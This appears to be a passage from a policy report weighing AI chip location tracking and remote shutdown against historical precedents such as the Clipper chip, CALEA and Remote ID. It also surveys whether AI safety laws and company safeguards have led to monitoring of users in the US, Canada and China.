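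Reber makes a strong case against secret access or remote shutdown, but ping checks need neither. The chip only has to sign a number and send it back, and the owner can know exactly what it is doing. Security specialists cited by TRT World think developers can add location checks without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data.

Monitoring software can leak, however. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 Nvidia chips, linked to nearly 300 organisations, through monitoring pages that anyone could open. The pages showed each chip's model and unique identifier, and Lava could see that nearly 60% of the chips were idle, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava had also found that outsiders could crash the monitoring tool, a flaw Nvidia has since fixed.

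The tool Lava examined is separate from Fleet Intelligence, though both use Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager. The leak happened because operators left their pages unprotected, so it isn't evidence that Nvidia's central service is insecure. But it shows that strangers can use even technical readings to learn which organisations own valuable chips. It also produced the kind of lead that supporters of tracking want, because 32 of the chips were advanced B300s with Chinese network addresses. Lava cautioned that the addresses could be misleading and that the discovery didn't prove a violation.

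Foreign customers may not want hardware that reports to an American company. CSIS warns that built-in monitoring could encourage them to choose other suppliers. Transformer names Huawei as one possible beneficiary, but Huawei's chips were still far behind American ones in 2025. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry groups called the proposed tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a study of whether they were feasible.

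Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests the company now considers this risk manageable, or at least smaller than the risk of angering Congress. It announced the requirement the day before Jensen Huang was due to face lawmakers about smuggling, so the decision is weak evidence of what its customers want. China's reaction is also hard to interpret, because Beijing has its own reasons to promote Chinese chips.

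*The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that location checks are better for exports than the alternative, in which BIS must either restrict sales broadly or accept large-scale smuggling. The November 2026 rule's licensing requirements for five whole countries give this argument some support. Better information about individual chips could make such broad restrictions unnecessary, but BIS could also keep the restrictions alongside location checks.

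**Later expansion.** The group also says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". BIS therefore can't use the Act to demand a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one, or Congress could require one later.

Some supporters of tracking have also discussed restricting or disabling chips remotely. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes that owners prove their chips' approximate location, without regulators monitoring the chips unilaterally. It adds that regulators might in future lock or slow down chips that were misbehaving or in a restricted place. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, connects tracking and remote shutdown to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang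 that likens AI chips to weapons of mass destruction. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation affiliated with the CAIS Action Fund. Plan A also includes off-switches, so critics have some basis for linking tracking to remote shutdown.

A ping check only requires a chip to identify itself. Adding a kill switch, which would shut the chip down on an outside command, would take more engineering, and the government would need authority beyond the Act to require one.

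The requirement to use tracking software has already expanded. Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as optional in December 2025, released it generally in May 2026, and made it compulsory for many foreign customers that November, when Congress hadn't yet passed the Act.

Tracking is more likely to expand from location to customers than to remote shutdown, because both sides agree that location alone doesn't reveal enough. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, which opposes the bill, points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The Atlantic Council, which supports the bill, wants to combine location data with continuous monitoring and information about a company's owners, leaders, behaviour and cloud security. BIS has already asked exporters for some of this under the November rule.

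### Checking the work itself

Technology for checking what chips compute is much less mature than technology for locating them. Companies already sell attestation, and developers have demonstrated ping checks on real chips. Privacy-preserving checks on workloads exist mostly as designs and small experiments. Nobody has shown that they work across a large commercial data centre whose operator is trying to cheat.

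*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting evidence about the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, in a way the operator can't tamper with. An inspector could use this evidence to check the operator's account of what the chips had done. But much remains to be done, because the proposal doesn't cover how to decide which work to allow, check whether the declared work complies, or find computers that the operator never declared.

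Other researchers have suggested secure areas inside processors, small chips that monitor memory traffic, and tamper-proof enclosures. Any of these might reduce what an inspector has to see. But the inspector and the owner would both have to trust the added equipment, and the Iraqi inspections showed how a government can misuse monitoring equipment.

Some rules already depend on how chips are used, although these tools aren't ready. For example, the exception for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule depends on what restricted companies run on the chips. If officials doubt an exporter's report, they don't yet have a proven technical check that keeps the data private, so they must trust the exporter's account or ask for more detailed records of its customers' work.

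## What happened when access or tracking was built into equipment?

The dispute over tracking AI chips repeats arguments about older equipment. Since the 1990s, the US government has asked or ordered companies to give police access to telephone calls, to weaken the encryption they sold abroad, and to make drones report their location. These cases show whether officials later widened such measures, whether outsiders exploited them, and whether they worked, although none of the measures was meant for AI safety.

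### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted the conversation so that nobody, including the police, could listen in. Matt Blaze, who was then starting his career as a security researcher at AT&T, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The government persuaded the company to replace the device's encryption with a chip that the National Security Agency had hurriedly designed. In return, the government agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

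The government announced this chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. It encrypted calls strongly, but the government kept a copy of every chip's secret key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Denning and Smid explain the procedure in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the programme, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers.

1. The factory gave each chip a serial number and a secret key. It split a copy of the key into two parts, each useless without the other. One part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and the other to the Treasury.
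2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key for that conversation. Each chip then sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". This held the temporary key, locked with the chip's own key (80 bits), the serial number (32 bits) and a checksum for detecting tampering (16 bits).
3. Police who had tapped the line opened the field with a key common to all Clipper chips and read the serial number.
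4. They sent the serial number and proof of their legal authority to both agencies, combined the two parts of the key, and decrypted the call.

A corrupt official could not have obtained a key alone. Police also had to erase the key when their authority to listen ended, and the system kept audit records. These were serious precautions against police misuse, but they all depended on government agencies following the government's rules.

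Blaze found a weakness that users could exploit. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid access field, but its only test of validity was a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try false fields until the chip accepted one, then communicate with strong encryption while police received a field they couldn't use. The New York Times reported the discovery on its front page in 1994.

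Denning and Smid replied that the search would take about 42 minutes, far too long for a phone call, and that AT&T's device gave users no way to test false fields. Blaze had used a related card meant for email, and Denning and Smid expected later versions to lock up after too many failed attempts. They added that people who didn't need to communicate with ordinary Clipper users could choose other encryption. That was a fair answer to Blaze, but it was awkward for the programme because criminals could do the same without any technical skill. According to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, documents the privacy group obtained from the FBI show that the bureau thought this kind of encryption had to be mandatory.

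Use of the Clipper chip stayed voluntary, and few people wanted it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone devices by early 1996, some of them without Clipper. Businesses boycotted the chip, and the scheme had failed within three years of its announcement, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023).

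Blaze doubts that his discovery made much difference. He thinks the growing database of keys would have been too attractive to spies, and that buyers would never have paid for special hardware when software could encrypt almost for free. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* gives most weight to the industry's argument that key escrow would hold back the worldwide growth of American technology companies. These explanations are compatible, because foreign customers had little reason to pay extra for a telephone that the US government could decrypt. The government tried similar schemes under the name "key recovery" but had abandoned them by the end of the decade.

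Police seem to have lost little evidence to encryption at first. In 2010 they encountered it in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and Blaze reports that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could usually find the readable text, or the key, on somebody's computer. These figures predate default encryption in popular messaging apps, so they are a poor guide to what police lose today.

Chip tracking is less likely than Clipper to fail commercially. Buyers of AT&T's Clipper devices could switch to encryption software, but no software can replace an H100, so buyers depend more on Nvidia than they did on AT&T.

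### Wiretaps in the telephone network

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994, requires telephone carriers to help police set up wiretaps or obtain call records when the police have a court order or other lawful authority, and prohibits interception without that authority (EPIC, 2025). To comply, carriers had to install equipment that could pick out one customer's calls and deliver them to the authorities.

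In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the 1994 law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary phone network, without a new vote in Congress. The FCC relied on a clause that lets it cover any service that replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange". In its order in the Federal Register (2005), the FCC interpreted the clause to include services that replace any part of what one subscriber used to do by telephone. The newly covered companies had until May 2007 to comply. An agency with the power to redefine a "covered chip" could widen a tracking rule in the same way, though it would normally have to publish a proposal and hear objections.

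CALEA has achieved its main aim. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) calls it a mainstay of American law enforcement. But equipment that lets police listen in can also help others listen in, and the clearest example is from Greece.

Vodafone Greece used Ericsson telephone exchanges that came with basic interception functions installed. To use these functions, an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for more hardware, software and passwords, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006). In 2004 and 2005, intruders bypassed this requirement by planting their own software in four exchanges. Spinellis, who analysed the case, explained that the software hid itself and used the exchanges' lawful-interception functions to copy calls.

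The intruders tapped more than a hundred phones. IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007) lists the prime minister, his defence and foreign ministers, senior military and police officials, activists and journalists among the targets. Investigators still had not identified a culprit when Blaze wrote *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007), which took the case as evidence that interception systems attract abuse. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, agreed but stressed the importance of good logs and procedures, which Spinellis found severely lacking in Greece. Better records might have exposed the intruders sooner, but the intruders could use this method only because Ericsson had already built interception functions into the exchanges.

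The American case is less clear. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several broadband providers and might have reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, Schneier (2024) took the report's wording to suggest that the hackers had attacked an intermediary between the government and the providers. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, later confirmed that hackers had copied some information that American authorities had requested under court orders. The hackers had also stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

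An official told Nextgov that the court orders handled under CALEA include orders to monitor foreign agents in the United States, but wouldn't say which of the systems handling them the hackers had reached. A list of those orders could show Beijing which of its spies the FBI had discovered.

These statements don't show that the hackers listened to calls through the wiretap equipment. The Record reported that they had penetrated several companies deeply and in some cases intercepted audio and text. Telephone companies also keep call records for their own purposes, so the hackers could probably have stolen most of what they took even if CALEA had never existed. The exception is the records of court-ordered surveillance, which a carrier holds only to help the authorities.

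### Encryption that was weak on purpose

While the American government was promoting Clipper, it also restricted exports of encryption it couldn't break. Companies could more easily get permission to export weaker encryption, such as RSA with a 512-bit key. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains that officials considered this strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the government to break.

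Web software therefore included both strong and "export-grade" encryption. At the start of a secure connection, a browser lists the types of encryption it supports and the server chooses one. President Clinton loosened the export rules in 1996, according to Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*, and by the end of the decade companies could sell strong encryption abroad without a special licence. But the new rules did not remove the weak versions from existing software, and many servers still accepted them in 2015.

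In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server changed the browser's request to ask for an export-grade key. The server sent one, and a bug made some browsers accept it even though they had asked for a stronger one. By then anyone could break such a key for about $100 and then impersonate the server (Adrian 2016, *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*).

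On 3 March 2015, 36.7% of HTTPS servers with trusted certificates supported the weak keys. A week later the figure was 6.5%, and a year later it was 1.8%. Visitors to these servers were in danger only if they used a vulnerable browser, as Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues point out. Adrian's rough test in the days after the disclosure found that 18% of page loads came from such browsers, though he describes the sample as biased and incomplete.

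A second attack, Logjam, did much the same to Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. Adrian, Halderman and colleagues spent a week on calculations for one widely used set of 512-bit numbers, after which they could break an individual connection in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of HTTPS sites among the web's million most popular were vulnerable. Some 82% of vulnerable servers used the same set of numbers, which explains why the 2015 version of the paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, gives 7% as the share of sites whose connections the team could break:

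8.4% × 0.82 ≈ 7%

These figures count vulnerable servers and don't show that criminals or spies exploited them. They still show that repealing a rule doesn't remove its effects from equipment. The export limits may have delayed strong encryption for some years, but they didn't keep it from foreigners permanently, and the deliberate weakness remained for about 15 years after the limits ended.

The fall from 36.7% to 6.5% in a week suggests that operators can fix such a problem quickly if it is in software. They couldn't fix a flaw built permanently into a chip, which might stay in use until its owner replaced it. But the slower gaming chips proposed in Plan A wouldn't necessarily create this danger, because making a chip slower doesn't by itself give outsiders access to it.

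### Drones that report their location

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Remote ID rule is closer to chip tracking because it concerns the location of equipment. During flight, most drones in the United States must broadcast a radio signal that anyone nearby can receive. The signal includes the drone's serial number, location and performance information, according to Justia's *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022). It also includes the position of the person flying the drone. It doesn't include a name, but the FAA can match the serial number to its register of owners.

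The FAA narrowed the rule before it took effect. Its first proposal was more intrusive because drones would have sent this information over a network instead of only broadcasting it locally. In DroneXL's *FAA's Remote ID for drones upheld in court* (2022), drone-policy specialist Brendan Schulman said he had considered the network version very invasive of pilots' privacy, and he credited the people who sent comments to the FAA with getting it changed.

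Tyler Brennan, who flew drones and owned a shop that sold them, argued that even the local broadcast amounted to constant government surveillance without a warrant. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in July 2022, reasoning that people almost always fly drones in public, where they can expect little privacy (D.C. Circuit, 2022). The court also noted that the rule doesn't give officials or private parties general access to owners' personal details, or provide for anyone to store the broadcasts and search them later. Brennan had challenged the rule as a whole rather than a particular use of it, so the decision doesn't settle whether police could build a history of one person's flights.

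This reasoning would only partly protect a chip-tracking law. Data centres are private buildings, and a location check is useful mainly because someone keeps the results and notices when a chip stops replying. Chip tracking therefore resembles the network version of Remote ID that the FAA abandoned. But a data centre's owner is usually a company, and the location of its chips reveals much less about anyone's life than a drone pilot's location does.

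Police got little use out of Remote ID at first. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the police agencies it contacted knew little about this "digital license plate" and that the FAA had few resources to help them (*Drones*, 2024). Officers who picked up a signal still needed the FAA to tell them who owned the drone. The FAA later told Fox News that it was still working on giving police access to its registration data. The rule imposed costs on drone owners before the authorities were ready to use the information, and the same could happen with chips if BIS received location reports but had too few investigators to follow them up.

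A stranger can also use the broadcast to find the person flying a drone, without any hacking, because the FAA deliberately made the signal public. A chip that replies only to a trusted server would avoid that problem, although the server's records would need protection.

### Content, location and the power to disable

Most of these cases concern access to content. A basic chip-tracking system would report only a chip's location, so an intruder could gain location data from it rather than content.

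| Power built into the equipment | Evidence from these cases | What an intruder could do | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to content | Clipper, CALEA, Greece and export-grade encryption | Read or hear private communications | Network taps that yield readable data |
| Reporting of location | Remote ID | Find the equipment or its user | Ping checks |
| Power to disable | None directly; Clipper's refusal to decrypt comes closest | Stop the equipment from working | The off-switches in Plan A |

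The Greek wiretaps and the FREAK attack are therefore good reasons to worry about taps in data centres, but weak arguments against ping checks. Remote ID is better evidence about location tracking, and it suggests that a government can limit a tracking system to a narrow purpose if the people affected object early enough. But Remote ID is only a few years old, and police could barely use it in 2024, so they had little opportunity to misuse it.

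Clipper offers some evidence about remote control because each chip withheld a function until it received the right data. Blaze got around that condition using only the chip's standard interface and some time. The owners of AI chips would have far more money at stake and complete physical access to the hardware, so designers of an off-switch should expect determined attempts to disable it.

They would also have to keep outsiders from using it. The interception functions in Greece were dangerous even though an operator had to pay to activate them. An off-switch that a government never intended to use could also be dangerous, because an outsider might use it. The danger would be greater under Plan A, because a government might blame its rival for an intruder's attack and retaliate.

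## Have AI rules led to monitoring of the people who use AI?

Three American states have passed laws to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and none of the laws requires developers to identify their users or monitor what those users do. California's governor signed the first, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

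### What the state laws require

The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's definition excludes companies that only use, host or build on another company's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

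Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The table compares the California text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

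| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time limit if the incident puts lives in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| People a large developer must name to the state | None | Major owners and contact staff | Major owners and contact staff |
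| Duty to identify or monitor users | None | None | None |

The most personal requirement in the table is that a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. Officials can learn from this list who controls an AI company, but they learn nothing about its customers.

Incident reports could occasionally concern a user. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If somebody used a model to make one of these weapons and people were in immediate danger, the developer would have to tell the police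 or another suitable authority within a day, and would presumably name the person if it could. But the laws don't require developers to search for such people, and the standard report has to include only a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

These laws can also affect users less directly, by turning voluntary monitoring into a legal obligation. A large developer has to comply with its own framework, and in California it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure. Suppose a company's framework says it will screen every conversation for attempts to build a biological weapon. The state didn't require the screening, but the company now breaks the law if it stops without first changing the framework. It can make that change if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, though it may be reluctant to explain in public why it is removing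 a safeguard.

Under the Illinois act, auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for checking compliance, which could include records of users' conversations if the developer promises in its framework to screen them. The developer may make auditors work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The act's stated reasons for such restrictions are trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security and public safety. Users' privacy isn't among them, although a developer could probably use the same restrictions to protect it.

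All three laws could also expand. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may eventually pose significant catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A state department must review the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but legislators would have to vote for them. New York's regulator has more freedom because it decides what information goes into a developer's disclosure statement, though the developer still provides the statement and is its subject.

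### The customer clause in SB 1047

California came much closer to requiring checks on customers in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Section 22604 of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* applied to companies that operate large computing clusters. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

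1. record the customer's identity, business purpose, email address, telephone number and source of payment, down to the credit card or cryptocurrency wallet
2. assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
3. check the information again before each further use on that scale
4. keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each connection
5. keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
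6. be able to shut down the customer's models promptly

A California State Assembly analysis called this a "know your customer" requirement. It is the clearest case of American legislators approving customer surveillance in the name of AI safety. The clause did not require the attorney general to get a court order for the records, and a log of connection times can show when particular employees were working.

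However, very few customers would have met the threshold. At the efficiency of the Grok 4 run, 10^26 operations would take about 5,600 H100s for a year and cost nearly $100 million. The bill also let cluster operators accept a company's contact details instead of an individual's, and it didn't require them to inspect the customer's data.

SB 53 contains no such clause. It demanded less than SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener also wrote, although critics of regulation often expect each new law to demand more than the last. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, not because of privacy concerns.

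### The federal proposal for cloud companies

The list of customer details in SB 1047 closely follows an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The order dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack their targets and then abandon the accounts. It directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers, and it specified the same payment details, contact details and connection records.

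President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a second requirement, under which cloud companies would have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that might help with malicious hacking. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined the two. It would have required companies to set up a customer identification programme, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report these training runs.

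Cloud companies and trade groups objected to the cost and to the range of services covered. They also warned that foreign customers would move to providers elsewhere and that criminals would sign up with stolen identities. American customers would probably have had to give some information too, as with the Remote Access Security Act.

The Biden administration left office without completing the rule, which appears never to have taken effect. Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office but kept his own 2021 order, so the legal basis for identity checks outlasted the one for reports on AI training. The 2026 export rules require checks on the customers of some foreign data centres, under a different law.

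The identity checks began as a response to hacking, and the first order did not mention frontier AI. People worried about AI then adopted the checks. That supports the critics' view that one control makes the next easier to write, but AI safety was not the reason for the original control.

### What AI companies monitor themselves

AI companies already monitor their users much more than any American safety law requires. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added programs called classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They run automatically on conversations, so they also affect people with no interest in weapons. But a program that blocks an answer without keeping a record is much less intrusive than one that saves the conversation for an employee to read.

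Identity checks affect fewer people. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some organisations that build software on its models for a government identity document before giving them access to its most advanced models. In February 2026 it began letting security specialists verify their identity to get more help with tasks that might otherwise look like hacking. It also has an access programme for biologists at approved institutions. Identity checks can spare legitimate researchers repeated refusals, but they also give the company a list of people who work on dangerous subjects.

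These measures are the best evidence that concern about catastrophic AI risks leads to monitoring of ordinary users. SB 53 can't have caused Anthropic to adopt its classifiers, because the governor signed it four months after they came into use. The companies may have hoped to avoid stricter rules, but they also had their own reasons, since no company wants its model to help start an epidemic.

Companies may also adopt "voluntary" safeguards under government pressure. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the American government temporarily banned Claude Fable because it feared that people would use the model for hacking and terrorism, and allowed its release again only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. He describes an informal arrangement in which companies "voluntarily" hold back a model until they can satisfy the government that it is safe from misuse by hackers. He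 doesn't say what Anthropic's extra safeguards were, but safeguards against misuse commonly involve screening what users ask. If these did, the government secured more monitoring without passing a law that users could read or challenge.

### The Canadian shooting

Companies also look for signs of ordinary violence. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seemed to be planning to hurt others, it sent the conversation to human reviewers. They could ban the account and, if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

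A shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 tested this policy. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier for posts describing scenarios of gun violence, but it didn't contact the police. According to the report quoted in Astral Codex Ten, some employees who debated the case saw the posts as a sign of possible real-world violence, but the company's leaders saw no credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm.

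Alexander uses the case to argue that Americans already live with the worst AI surveillance they can imagine, in which a company monitors conversations and reports people who say anything wrong. OpenAI did monitor conversations, but it had a high threshold for reporting them, and this case fell below it. People later criticised the company for keeping the information from the police.

A lower threshold would probably have led to a report in this case, but it would also produce many mistaken reports. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Its software flags nine of the ten, but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. The company would have flagged about 10,000 innocent people along with the nine who are planning an attack. Human reviewers can remove most of the mistakes, but only by reading private conversations, and the police would have to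 investigate whoever remained. These numbers are invented, but any search for a rare crime in a large population has this problem.

OpenAI reportedly agreed to refer more cases to the police after Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned its executives to Ottawa. Canada had no AI law specifying when the company had to report a user. The government's earlier bills on AI and online harms had both lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The government therefore responded first by putting political pressure on one company. Such pressure can change a reporting policy much faster than a new law can.

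The American frontier AI laws wouldn't have required a report either. Describing shootings to a chatbot is not a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, because the model hasn't provided a weapon of mass destruction, acted on its own or escaped control. If Canada or another country makes such reports compulsory, it will do so because of violent crime.

### Age checks for chatbots

Laws to protect children have created more duties that affect users than laws on catastrophic risk have. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots", which people use for friendship or emotional support. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot isn't human and to apply extra safeguards with users they know to be minors, according to a list of state laws in Mondaq.

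The Californian law applies to minors the operator knows about, so it doesn't by itself require the operator to find out everyone's age. Colorado's HB 26-1263, by contrast, requires operators of conversational AI services to use reasonable or accepted methods to estimate the age of account holders or users. If the result is a minor, the operator must limit explicit or harmful answers and may not offer points or similar rewards. This requirement also affects adults, because a company can't identify the minors without assessing everyone.

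In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from information such as the times of day when the person is active. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document. Most users therefore don't have to show identification, but the system analyses how they use ChatGPT.

Some of these laws also depend on software examining users' messages. Connecticut's SB 5 requires AI companions to have procedures for recognising language about self-harm and referring the user to mental health services. The software needn't identify the user to the government, and the user may welcome the help. California requires operators of AI companions to report certain figures each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

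The Connecticut law also has a clause on catastrophic AI risk, which only protects employees of frontier AI developers who report such risks. A separate clause requires some social media companies to verify users' ages or get a parent's consent before showing algorithmic feeds to minors. Saying that a law on catastrophic AI risk introduced age verification would therefore be true but misleading, which is why it helps to read these statutes clause by clause.

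The federal government has also treated child protection separately. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a national framework that would override many state AI laws but leave state child-safety protections alone. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 then asked Congress to require age assurance on AI services that minors are likely to use, for example by having a parent confirm a child's age. The recommendation has no legal force, but it shows that an administration that opposed much of the states' AI regulation supported age checks. That is strong evidence that the checks would exist without AI safety laws. They also follow years of similar rules for social media and pornography.

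California's AI Transparency Act, as amended, could also affect people who never use AI. It requires makers of cameras and recording devices to embed hidden information in new photographs, videos and audio by default, so that people can tell them from AI-generated content. According to Mondaq, large online platforms must also provide some information about where content came from. If the hidden data identified a particular camera, rather than only the type of camera, it could help somebody trace an anonymous photographer.

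### China's rules

China is the clearest case of AI regulation leading to surveillance, because its government wrote political control into the rules from the start. Its regulations on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, took effect in January 2023. They require companies to verify users' real identities, for example by phone or identity-card number, before letting them publish through the service.

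Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and work in three main ways:

- Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity.
- A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.
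- A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn or restrict that user, keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

A technical standard of February 2024 turned the political requirements into a test. A provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, which would also concern regulators in democracies, as well as challenges to the state. A company has to meet the standard for all of them, so its engineers use the same filters and procedures to prevent ordinary harm and to suppress political speech.

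The rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, extend this system to emotional companionship. A draft published in December 2025 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. If a user threatened suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also repeated the ban on content that endangers national security. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules.

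Parts of the draft resemble the laws in California and Connecticut, which also try to protect lonely or suicidal users. They differ mainly in what happens to the information when a company detects a forbidden conversation. Chinese companies already have to know who many of their users are, and they answer to a government that punishes political dissent. China had internet censorship and real-name registration long before chatbots, so its AI rules extended an existing system of control. Its example is good evidence of how a government with such a system will use safety rules, but it gives little support to the claim that safety rules create one where none exists.

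### Which reasons led to monitoring?

| Measure | Main reason | Required by law? | What it means for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | Catastrophic risk | Yes | No identification; developers must keep their own promises about monitoring |
| SB 1047's customer clause | Catastrophic risk | No, the governor vetoed it | Identity and connection records for very large cloud customers |
| Cloud proposal of 2024 | Hacking, then foreign AI training | No, it appears never to have become final | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers |
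| Companies' screening and identity checks | Catastrophic risk and crime | Not originally, but frameworks may now make them binding | Automated checks on requests; identity documents for some users |
| Referral to police | Violent crime | Not in the Canadian case | Staff may read and report conversations |
| Chatbot age checks | Child protection | Yes in Colorado | An age estimate for adults and children |
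| Detection of self-harm | Suicide prevention | Yes in Connecticut | Automated checks on messages |
| Hidden labels in photographs | Deception | Yes in California | Data about the origin of each file |
| Chinese AI rules | Political control, as well as crime and child protection | Yes | Real names, filtered answers and reports to the authorities |

Outside China, the laws in this table that require companies to assess users or their messages are about children, suicide and deception. The measures motivated by fear of catastrophe either failed to become law or began as company policy. This counts against the claim that AI safety laws have already led to mass monitoring. It is weaker evidence about the future, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the duties in the other two laws start only in 2027 and 2028.

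The companies' own screening deserves the most attention because it already covers very large numbers of people. The state laws require developers to publish their frameworks, which should help outsiders notice when screening expands. But developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and they have a good reason not to reveal exactly what their classifiers look for, since that would help people evade them. Users may therefore learn that a company screens their conversations but not what would lead an employee to read one.

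## What happened after earlier rules that required identification and record-keeping?

Banks, telephone companies and adult websites had to identify their customers or keep records on them well before anyone proposed similar duties for cloud companies. The banking rules have mostly expanded over more than fifty years. Courts or legislators ended several of the telephone rules, but governments usually brought them back in another form.

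### Bank records

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the US Treasury require banks to keep records of their customers' transactions and report large cash transactions. In 1972 the Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in a single day. It has never adjusted the threshold for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Each report gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer number.

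Inflation has therefore widened the rule without anyone voting for it. GAO calculated that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept pace with prices. Assuming 3% inflation a year since then, it would now be:

$72,880 × 1.03³ ≈ $80,000

Because of inflation, the rule's reporting threshold is now worth about an eighth of what it was when the Treasury set it. GAO estimates that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

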